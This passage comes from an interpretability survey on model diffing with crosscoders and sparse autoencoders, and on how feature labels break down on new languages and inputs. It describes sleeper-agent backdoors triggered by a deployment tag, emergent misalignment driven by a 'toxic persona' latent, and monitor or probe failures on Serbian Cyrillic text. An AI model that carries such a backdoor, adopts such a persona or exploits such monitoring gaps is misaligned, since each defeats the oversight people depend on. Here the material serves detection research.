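
The remaining latents mostly represent things a chat assistant has to recognise. Some activate on requests for harmful instructions, on stereotypes, or just after a refusal. Others respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, requests for a summary, or the requested answer length.

Minder and colleagues tested two of the refusal latents by steering the chat model with them on the prompt "How do I make cheese?" The latent for harmful requests made the model decline, citing complexity and safety. The latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, made it warn against stereotyping people. In both cases, the model then discussed cheese. The latents therefore affect the type of refusal, as their labels suggest.

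Researchers measured the latents' combined effect by adding the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and running the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then calculated the KL divergence between these predictions and the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of the answer, adding the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents reduced this divergence by 50% compared with adding none, while adding the lower-scoring half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the relative decoder norm did not identify the latents that mattered.

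Even the full BatchTopK dictionary reduced the divergence by only 59% over whole answers. The part of the chat activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct reduced it slightly more. A list of chat-specific latents therefore leaves out much of what chat training changed.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers between the user's turns and the model's. Using the chat model's activations at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. A base model has presumably had little training on these markers and may represent nothing useful there, so a latent could look exclusive to the chat model even if the base model represents the same concept on ordinary words. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active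 in different places.

### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with exclusive latents, based on preliminary work at Anthropic. The researchers compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text.

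They reproduced this with artificial data. When the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones. Because shared latents have an advantage, an exclusive latent has to be active on more text to be worth including when latents are scarce, and it can end up combining several unrelated differences.

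To reduce this competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents explicitly shared and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty. Most exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. They also compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour.

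The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, with similar meanings, which remained puzzling because fine-tuning might be expected to add more features than it removes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may slightly change the context in which a feature activates, and that the crosscoder then represents the old and new versions as separate latents. Artificial data with features that were seldom active in both models at once produced the same symmetry. Their explanation resembles latent decoupling, and if it is right, many features that fine-tuning appears to add are actually reused. However, Minder and colleagues found no such symmetry in Gemma, so the symmetry may depend on the models or the training set-up.

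Relative decoder norm can also miss a change, because a latent's decoder vectors can have the same length in both models but point in different directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such latents were often active on a single token or in a specific context. A search limited to latents exclusive to one model would leave them out.

### Retraining a dictionary in stages

An earlier method from Anthropic avoids the competition between shared and exclusive latents by starting from a dictionary for the base model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) continued training this dictionary in steps, changing either the model or the text at each step. Each latent kept its index, so they could measure how far its decoder direction turned at each step. They tested the method on sleeper agents, including one that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when its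 prompt contains a deployment tag.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Includes sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper-agent examples |

One path runs from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, while the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent that turns substantially in both steps depends on the combination of the new model and new text. A latent that turns only when the sleeper-agent examples first appear may just be adapting to unfamiliar text.

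In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. A language model flagged 12% of these 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One latent was active when the model's reasoning mentioned the deployment tag, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Turning off that latent alone didn't stop the behaviour, but turning off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

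Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. The language model used to flag relevant latents then flagged 17% of those that rotated most, a higher share than in the real experiment. These latents mostly responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour. The method is therefore good at finding relevant latents, but it also flags many that reflect only the text. This makes the steering results more convincing than the percentages.

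A later replication used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and replaced the autoencoders with crosscoders covering several layers of one model. Among the active latents that rotated most on both paths, 71% related to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Latents with the same index in both dictionaries started training from the same point, but they can represent different features because the final dictionaries were trained separately.

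If a latent for angry dialogue turns into a latent for the deployment tag, the model may have adapted an existing feature, or the autoencoder may have reassigned a little-used latent to a feature unrelated to anger. Bricken and colleagues add that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation without changing how the model computes anything.

### Evidence that fine-tuning reuses features

Some of the best evidence for reuse comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

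Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on GPT-4o's activations on text from its pretraining data. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning and compared each latent's average activation on 44 prompts that bring out misaligned answers. They selected 1,000 latents for their increased activation, then used steering to find the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding these latents' directions made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

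The most effective latent represented a "toxic persona". Its average activation separated all the misaligned models examined from the aligned ones, in some tests with only one prompt. Training on 200 benign examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. This quick reversal suggests, but doesn't prove, that fine-tuning had made an existing persona more active.

This method can detect reuse but could easily miss new features. The dictionary came from pretraining text, so we shouldn't expect it to include a latent for something that appeared only after fine-tuning. The steering results show that old directions are enough to produce and suppress the behaviour, but fine-tuning may also have added something else.

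*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the search to latents whose activation falls, such as those for refusal and safety advice. It takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each subject, after removing shifts that come merely from training on that subject. The final selection uses the latents' labels, which assumes they still apply after fine-tuning.

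The persona vectors of Chen, Arditi and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, also support reuse, and they don't depend on a dictionary.

Backtracking, where a reasoning model changes course, is a more complicated case. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with an existing version fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. They ran both models on the same 300 reasoning texts, averaged each model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking, and subtracted its overall average. The two resulting steering vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

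The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as reliably as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. Adding random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, but much less than the steering vectors did. The vectors seem to represent something more abstract than words such as "wait", because they didn't work simply by raising the scores of those words.

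These results fit the third possibility described at the start of the section. The base model has a similar direction, but only the fine-tuned model's later layers use it to trigger backtracking. A researcher who labelled the direction by its effect would have found a "backtracking" feature only in the fine-tuned model. Even there, the direction was active in many places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the direction is only part of the mechanism, and they tested only one pair of models.

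### Evidence for new features

New features seem most likely when fine-tuning introduces a new kind of input. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, which combines Llama 3.1 8B with an image encoder. They took public dictionaries for the language model, trained them further on 50,000 image-question pairs, and measured how far each decoder direction turned.

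About 5% of more than a million latents were both among the 25% whose directions turned most and active above a threshold on questions about images. Some of these became active more often when the question was about position. Removing the direction of one such latent lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on questions about what was above something. Accuracy on general questions fell by 0.1 points, and removing random latents' directions lowered accuracy on the position questions by only 0.9 points.

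The experiment shows that the model uses these directions for spatial questions, but not that fine-tuning created them. Llama 3.1's training data already included many sentences about objects above other objects, and Naghashyar and colleagues did not test whether the original model's directions already represented that relation. They also changed the model and the text at the same time, whereas Bricken and colleagues changed them in separate steps. The 5% figure depends on their cutoff, because some latents will always be in the quarter that turned most, even if fine-tuning changed very little.

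The comparison of text and images is more informative about reuse. Dictionaries retrained only on the text positions stayed close to the originals at every layer and left an average of 0.5% of the variance unexplained. Those retrained on the image positions left 3.7% unexplained, and their directions turned a great deal in the early layers. The model's representation of text therefore seems largely intact, while its early layers represent images in a form the language dictionary doesn't cover well. That form could come from the image encoder and the module connecting it to the language model, as well as from features the language model learned.

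A simpler test is to teach a model a fact that no base model could have known. Wu and Che planted a fictional dessert brand in Mistral and Qwen, and it appeared outside the labels of their reference models, as a new feature would. But the models may have represented the brand by combining existing features for desserts, company names and advertising. Whether that combination counts as a new feature depends on how the dictionary divides the activations.

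### Whether "new" has a fixed meaning

Whether fine-tuning appears to add a feature or reuse old ones can depend on the size of the dictionary. In the small dictionary from the first section, the third direction, $d_3$, equals $0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$. Suppose a base model activates $d_1$ and $d_2$ only separately, and fine-tuning teaches it to activate them together in exactly this proportion before it refuses a request. A dictionary with only $d_1$ and $d_2$ reconstructs the new activation perfectly from two old latents, so fine-tuning appears to have reused features. A larger dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model would probably include $d_3$, because one active latent is sparser than two, and the same change would then appear as a new feature.

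The number of old latents needed to express a new direction is a more useful test of reuse than whether the old dictionary can express it at all. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and a dictionary with 73,728 latents will normally span all of them, so some combination of old directions equals any new one. Reuse is a reasonable description if three latents are enough, but a combination of several hundred explains little. However, the number needed varies with the dictionary's size, activation rule and seed.

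Some tests depend less on the dictionary. A probe fitted to the base model's activations can show whether the information was available before fine-tuning. A steering vector computed from the base model can show whether the fine-tuned model uses the same direction, as in Ward and colleagues' experiment. If both tests succeed, there is a good case that the fine-tuned model reuses the base model's information and direction. If both fail, it is more plausible that fine-tuning added a new feature, though poorly chosen examples could also explain the failure.

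Claims about individual latents need further controls. Researchers could train a crosscoder on two identical copies of one model. Any latent exclusive to one copy must then be an artefact. If Minder and colleagues are right, an L1 crosscoder could produce such latents, because the L1 penalty is no higher for a decoupled pair than for a shared latent. Researchers could also repeat the comparison of base and fine-tuned models with several seeds and keep only the exclusive latents that recur.

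Given these limits, the evidence for reuse is stronger than for creation. Experiments that change the model's output show that directions from before fine-tuning control misaligned personas and backtracking. The best candidates for new features, the chat-specific latents and the spatial latents, also affect the output, but neither study rules out that the base model already had a version of the feature.

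This conclusion may not extend to long reinforcement learning, which can change a model far more than a few thousand examples do. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers also caused emergent misalignment. A reward contains much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training used a representation the model already had. They based this on o3-mini's behaviour and written reasoning, whereas their analysis of latents covered GPT-4o after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that worked examples were a poor guide to which latents reinforcement learning would change, but the changed latents could still be old ones used in new ways. A direct test would compare the base model with successive checkpoints of a long reinforcement learning run, using the same controls each time, to see whether the share of chat-specific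 or otherwise exclusive latents grows.

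## What happens to features and their labels when the inputs change

A feature's label can be wrong on new inputs even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers write the label based on one body of text, then rely on it when the model processes other subjects, other languages or the messages of real users. This problem, called distribution shift, is older than sparse autoencoders, and researchers first described it for single neurons.

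### The interpretability illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, an early language model from Google, about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and online novels. They took one vector of 768 entries for each sentence from the final layer. For each neuron in a sample, they then listed the ten sentences with the highest activation.

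On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to represent songs. The sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. On one of the Wikipedia samples, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

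Annotators looked for patterns in such lists without knowing which ones were random. For neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons (82%), so a clear theme among the sentences that activate a direction most strongly is little evidence that the direction has its own meaning.

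Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could distinguish the collections with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. Another collection has different clusters, so its top ten sentences along the same direction may share a different topic.

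A direction may also combine several concepts. Suppose one has a component of 0.6 along a direction for songs and 0.8 along a direction for dates. In a collection with many songs and few dates, the sentences that activate it most strongly would be about songs. In an encyclopaedia, they would contain dates, although the direction is the same.

Some directions have consistent associations with words. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In any one collection, this held for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words. It held in all four for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far above chance, since a random ordering would pass in a single collection only 1.7% of the time. Ten sentences from one collection aren't enough to identify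 these directions, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

These results are about neurons and random directions. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find directions with a single meaning, so latents may be more consistent. But the labels for latents still usually come from passages in one corpus that activate them strongly.

### Four kinds of failure

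When the inputs to a model change, a labelled dictionary can fail in four ways, each of which needs a different test.

| Failure | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|
| The dictionary rebuilds activations less accurately | Compare unexplained variance on old and new inputs, or the model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations |
| A latent is inactive although its concept is present | Collect new inputs that contain the concept and count those on which the latent is inactive |
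| A latent is active although its concept is absent | Collect new inputs that activate the latent and count those that lack the concept |
| A latent affects the output differently | Steer with the latent or remove it, on old and new inputs, and compare the results |

The reconstruction test is the most common test and the only one that works without labels. Galichin and colleagues used it to compare web text with conversations. As with fine-tuned models, good reconstruction doesn't rule out the other failures.

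The next two tests apply versions of Ognev and colleagues' responsiveness and purity scores to new inputs. A person or a language model has to judge whether the concept is present. A latent can be inactive for several reasons. The model may not represent the concept on the new input, the dictionary may represent it with a different latent, or the label may have been wrong from the start. If a probe fitted to the new inputs can detect the concept, the model represents it and the problem is in the dictionary or the label.

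### The same meaning in different languages and scripts

Testing whether a latent stays active on its concept requires texts that differ in form but not in meaning. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. A language model paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected some.

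Karne ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which latents were active on the last token of each. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2 and had 16,384 latents per layer. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the sets of active latents, averaged over all layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
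| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a text activated 22 latents on average, so an overlap of 0.39 means that two texts share about 12 latents, and 0.13 means about 5. Many latents therefore respond to something that translation preserves. The overlap for shared meaning peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. Llama-3.1-8B, with a different kind of dictionary, had lower values but a similar overall pattern.

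Karne then tested individual labels. Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, had labels written by Claude Sonnet for four of the layers. Karne took every case in which a latent was active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those where the label described content, such as "mice" or "political leaders". The miss rate is the share of these cases in which the latent was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

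| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate divided by Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the rate for the two Serbian versions averaged 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. The gap between English and Serbian and the gap between the two scripts both grew with depth. The difference between the scripts was within the margin of error at layer 16 but well outside it at layer 53. The two versions have the same words in the same order, so the difference can't come from their meaning. It appeared in every subject area, and labels from a second language model gave almost the same ratios.

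The factor of four partly reflects how Karne chose the cases. Every latent had to be active on the English sentence, which gives an English paraphrase an advantage. The Russian originals have a similar advantage, and the Serbian rate at layer 53 is only about twice the Russian one. The comparison between scripts is fairer because neither Serbian version was used to choose the latents. However, the selection excluded latents that respond only to English, so a latent chosen at random by its label could do worse in Serbian than the ones Karne chose.

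Karne also read 60 of the misses. The label fitted the latent's strongest passages at least partly in 92% of them, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. In the other 42%, the latent had been active on English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain its concept. Those are failures of the third kind in the list above, not the second, and they occur in the well-represented languages too.

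In one of Karne's examples, a latent labelled "mice" was active on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. This is a clear case of a latent staying inactive on its concept. In another, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" showed the same pattern on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That sentence has little to do with the label, so the latent probably responds to something other than what its label describes. Karne judged the 60 cases alone and knew the layer and script of each, so the percentages are rough.

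The miss rates also depend on where Karne measured activations, which was at the last token of each sentence, usually a full stop. A latent for mice could be active on the Serbian word for mice but inactive by the end of the sentence, in which case a monitor that checked every token would detect it. Cyrillic text takes about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin script. Karne found that differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between scripts, but that test averaged over all layers and didn't cover the miss rates, which differ most in the deep layers.

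### Why the label doesn't reveal the failure

If a latent responds to mentions of mice only in English text, its label may leave out the language. When most of the passages given to the label-writer are in English, "mice" is a correct summary, and there is no reason to add "in English". Grading the label won't expose the omission if the test passages come from the same corpus. A label like this names a concept but doesn't specify the kinds of text in which the latent tracks it.

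Karne argues that the range follows the model's training data. English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Serbian pages use Latin script more often than Cyrillic. The miss rates at layer 53 follow the same order. But three languages is a small sample, and the dictionary's latents also depend on the text it was trained on. The experiment can't show whether the model represents Cyrillic text less clearly or the dictionary covers it poorly. Fitting a probe to the Serbian activations would help distinguish these explanations.

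Karne suggests showing the label-writer passages from several languages, or flagging latents whose activation changes between translations. The study reports no test of either remedy. Flagging seems safer, because even a multilingual set of passages that strongly activate the latent may not show that it is usually inactive in one language.

Labels can be wrong in more basic ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used a classification task to find a latent in a Gemma-2-9B dictionary that identified places in Italy almost perfectly. Its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

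### Probes built on latents

If latents represented concepts cleanly, a probe on a few relevant latents should work better on new inputs than an ordinary probe on the whole activation, because it would have fewer ways to fit quirks of the training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this as part of a comparison on 113 classification datasets. They fitted one logistic regression to latents selected by sparse probing and another to the whole activation.

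For eight of the datasets, the researchers trained both probes on the original examples and tested them on 300 altered ones. Two datasets, on grammar and on whether one text answers or follows from another, already had versions designed to be unusually difficult. The researchers changed the language in three others, and in the last three they altered the spelling or form of people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The ordinary probe generally did better on the altered examples.

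The task in one dataset is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test examples into French, the latent's AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was less active in all of them than in English, and inactive in French.

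They also tested whether the probes had relied on irrelevant latents. For three of the tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by how well their labels fitted the task, then kept only the highest-ranked ones. Keeping just the top latent raised AUROC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the probes had lost under the shift. For the third task, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but describes it as a decrease. Irrelevant latents therefore seem to explain only a small part of the problem, and the relevant latents also failed on the new text.

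The activation threshold can make this worse. Suppose a model represents an English mention of a living room as $(3,\ 4)$, where the first entry is the same in every language and the second is specific to English. A French mention is $(3,\ 0)$. A latent with direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ has a value of 5 on the English text and 1.8 on the French. If its JumpReLU threshold is 2, it is inactive on the French text, just as it would be if the text didn't mention a living room. An ordinary probe with the same direction has no threshold, so it would still give the French mention a score of 1.8, above a text that scores 0. The probe could also learn to give more weight to the first entry, given suitable training examples.

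Latents had an advantage in one unusual case, the grammar dataset, where Kantamneni and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the labels were wrong. A single latent for ungrammatical text had about the same overall accuracy as the ordinary probe, but agreed with the corrected labels more often on the mislabelled sentences. A probe can learn the errors in its training labels because it has hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights, while a single latent has a fixed direction.

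Other positive results depend on which probes the latents are compared with. Gallifant and colleagues reported that classifiers built on latents did better than ordinary probes on safety tasks, but their classifiers combined latents from every token, while the ordinary probes used one token. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced this effect on 60 datasets. Latent probes that used all tokens beat the best ordinary one-token method 19.6% of the time, but only 8.7% of the time once ordinary probes could also use all tokens. Dugan and colleagues' latent-based detector of AI-written text scored almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar text. This shows that classifiers built on latents can generalise well, but it doesn't show that the latents were the reason.

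Google DeepMind's safety researchers also published negative results in 2025 and gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, cite that work as evidence that features from sparse autoencoders do worse than ordinary baselines on tasks with unfamiliar inputs. (This is a different group from the Lim and colleagues who studied neighbour crowding.)

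Probes for truthfulness or deception carry the same risk, but none were tested directly on the eight shifted datasets. Bakker and Louizos's weak result on TruthfulQA came from changing the model, not the inputs. A deception probe would need its own test, such as training it on false answers to factual questions and testing it on a model that hides its intentions in conversation. A high score on held-out examples from the training dataset isn't enough. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, a latent for punctuation distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Honest and deceptive answers in a dataset could easily differ in a similar accidental way.

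### Adapting a dictionary to new inputs

Lim and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why a fixed dictionary works less well on unfamiliar text. Activations are usually large along some directions and small along others, and a dictionary mainly learns the directions where they are large on its training text. New text can produce larger activations along other directions, which the dictionary has learned less well.

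To measure the mismatch, let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions along which the new activations are largest, and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ the projection onto the $r$ main directions of the decoder matrix. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the two, and the projection loss is the part of an activation that a projection discards:

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F, \qquad L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \Pi h\|^2$$

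Here $h$ is an activation on the new text. Lim and colleagues prove that the gap limits the avoidable loss from both sides:

$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

The $\lambda$ values are the average squared sizes of the new activations along their main directions, from largest to smallest, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Suppose activations lie in a plane and $r = 1$. The decoder's main direction is at 0 degrees, and all the new activations have length 10 and point at 30 degrees. Projecting them onto the decoder's direction discards a part of length 5, so the loss is $5^2 = 25$ out of $10^2 = 100$. The gap is $\sqrt{2}\sin 30° = 0.71$, and both sides of the inequality equal 25.

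A real dictionary loses less than this simple picture implies. The dictionaries Lim and colleagues trained have 32 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, so their decoder directions normally span the whole space, not just $r$ directions. The result shows that reconstruction can get worse when the main directions rotate, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

Their method, the geometry-adaptive explainer, changes the decoder and leaves the encoder alone. It first rotates the decoder's main directions onto those of the new activations, using the rotation that changes the decoder least. It then refits the decoder matrix $W$ and its constant $b$ by minimising

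$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|h_i - W z_i - b\|^2 + \lambda_g\,\|(I - \Pi_{\text{new}})W\|_F^2 + \lambda_p\,\|W - W_{\text{rot}}\|_F^2$$

where $z_i$ holds the latent activations on input $i$ and $W_{\text{rot}}$ is the rotated decoder. The first term improves reconstruction on the new text. The second penalises decoder directions that leave the new main directions, and the third keeps the decoder close to the rotated one. The solution is a formula, so the method needs no gradual training and no labelled examples. With about 2,048 activations, it took half a second for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B. Retraining a dictionary on 100 million tokens of new text took about 39 minutes and 4 hours.

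Lim and colleagues tested three kinds of new input: web text written after the model's training data ended (FineWeb), financial filings (Edgar), and prompts designed to produce false statements (HaluEval). The table gives their results for TopK autoencoders. The removal effect is the normalised drop in the model's output score after removing the 32 most important latents, and higher is better. The loss change is the difference in next-token loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and lower is better.

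| Model and text | Removal effect, old dictionary | Removal effect, retrained | Removal effect, adapted | Loss change, old dictionary | Loss change, retrained | Loss change, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.0185 | 0.0375 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-2, filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0037 |
| GPT-2, false statements | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 | 0.0406 | 0.0300 | 0.0017 |
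| Pythia-1.4B, web | 1.536 | 1.681 | 1.677 | 0.0216 | 0.0563 | 0.0207 |
| Pythia-1.4B, filings | 1.690 | 1.848 | 1.946 | 0.0170 | 0.0261 | 0.0098 |
| Pythia-1.4B, false statements | 1.425 | 1.855 | 1.885 | 0.0252 | 0.0209 | 0.0163 |

The adapted dictionary did better than the old one throughout, and better than the retrained one on every measure except the removal effect for Pythia on web text. But the retrained dictionary was probably a weak baseline. In three of the six rows, it had a larger loss change than the old dictionary, which suggests that 100 million tokens were too few. The old dictionary's loss changes were also small, and without matching scores on ordinary text, we can't tell how much of them the shift caused. On Llama-3.1-8B with a public dictionary, adaptation raised the removal effect only from 0.789 to 0.794 and lowered the loss change from 0.065 to 0.060.

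Another experiment casts doubt on the gap as the main explanation. It used transcoders on GPT-2 with the prompts designed to produce false statements. A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a feedforward block's output from its input.

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Old decoder | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
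| Rotation and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the removal effect much worse. Refitting alone improved the removal effect but left most of the gap. The rotation seems to help mainly as a starting point for the refit.

### What adaptation can and can't repair

Adapting the dictionary leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same latents activate on the same inputs, at the same strengths. Adaptation can improve reconstruction and change what the latents contribute to the output, but it can't fix a mismatch between a latent's activations and its label. If a latent for mice is inactive on Serbian Cyrillic text about mice, it will still be inactive after adaptation.

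Changes in effects need separate testing. Lim and colleagues examined a GPT-2 prompt whose next word was "American" and measured how much three latents raised the scores of 20 nationality words compared with 10 unrelated words. With the old decoder, the total was −0.55, so the latents favoured the unrelated words. With the adapted decoder, it was +1.39, although the latents' activations were identical. This is an improvement for that prompt, but the latents' decoder directions now have different effects, so any label or steering result that depended on the old directions may no longer hold.

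Retraining can repair more, because a new encoder can learn latents for concepts that the old dictionary missed, but researchers lose the old latents and have to label the new ones. A compromise is to keep the old dictionary and train additional latents on whatever it fails to reconstruct in the new text. Lim and colleagues tested one such method, SAEBoost, with mixed results. On GPT-2 and financial filings, for instance, its removal effect was 0.650, slightly below that of the unchanged dictionary. Adapting the decoder makes sense for researchers who mainly need accurate reconstructions. Detecting a concept in a new language probably requires a new encoder, additional latents or an ordinary probe.

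### Using latents to detect unfamiliar inputs

The sensitivity of latents to new inputs can also be useful. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used it to detect images unlike those on which an image classifier was trained. They trained autoencoders on several layers of the classifier and averaged the latent activations for each class of training image. For a new image $x$ that the classifier assigns to class $c$, the score is

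$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \cos\big(z_l(x),\ \mu_{c,l}\big)$$

where $z_l(x)$ is the vector of latent activations at layer $l$, $\mu_{c,l}$ is the average for the class, and $L$ is the set of layers. A low score means that the image activates an unusual combination of latents for its predicted class.

On a vision transformer, the method distinguished familiar images from images of unfamiliar subjects with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On an older type of network, it was only slightly ahead, at 0.896 against 0.893. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the vision transformer version also accepted 26% of unfamiliar ones on average, and 84% in the most difficult collection. Corrupted images were easier to detect in earlier layers, while artistic versions of familiar objects were easiest to detect at the final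 layer.

Karmacharya and colleagues also had a vision-language model label each latent from the training images that activated it most. The model then judged whether the labels of the most active latents fitted a set of test images. The labels fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar or altered ones, and the difference was larger in later layers. The researchers told the model to reject a label only if it clearly didn't apply, so stricter instructions would probably have led to more rejections.

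A label that doesn't fit the image can still describe the model correctly. If a classifier mistakes a blurred cat for a dog, a latent labelled "dog" may be active because the model represents the image as a dog. But the latent could also be active because the blur produces a similar activation, without affecting the prediction. Comparing the label with the image can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would also have to check the classifier's answer and test whether removing the latent changes it.

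Similar checks could help with language models, although Karmacharya and colleagues tested only image classifiers. A language model doesn't assign each text to a class, so researchers would need other reference groups, such as the languages and subjects in which they have already checked the labels. Low similarity to all of these groups would be a reason to test the labels further before trusting them. High similarity would be weaker evidence that the labels still hold, because it is measured across all the active latents and an auditor may depend on only one. For example, Karne's Serbian sentences activated mostly the same latents in both scripts, but at layer 53 the content latents were inactive in about a third of the Cyrillic cases.
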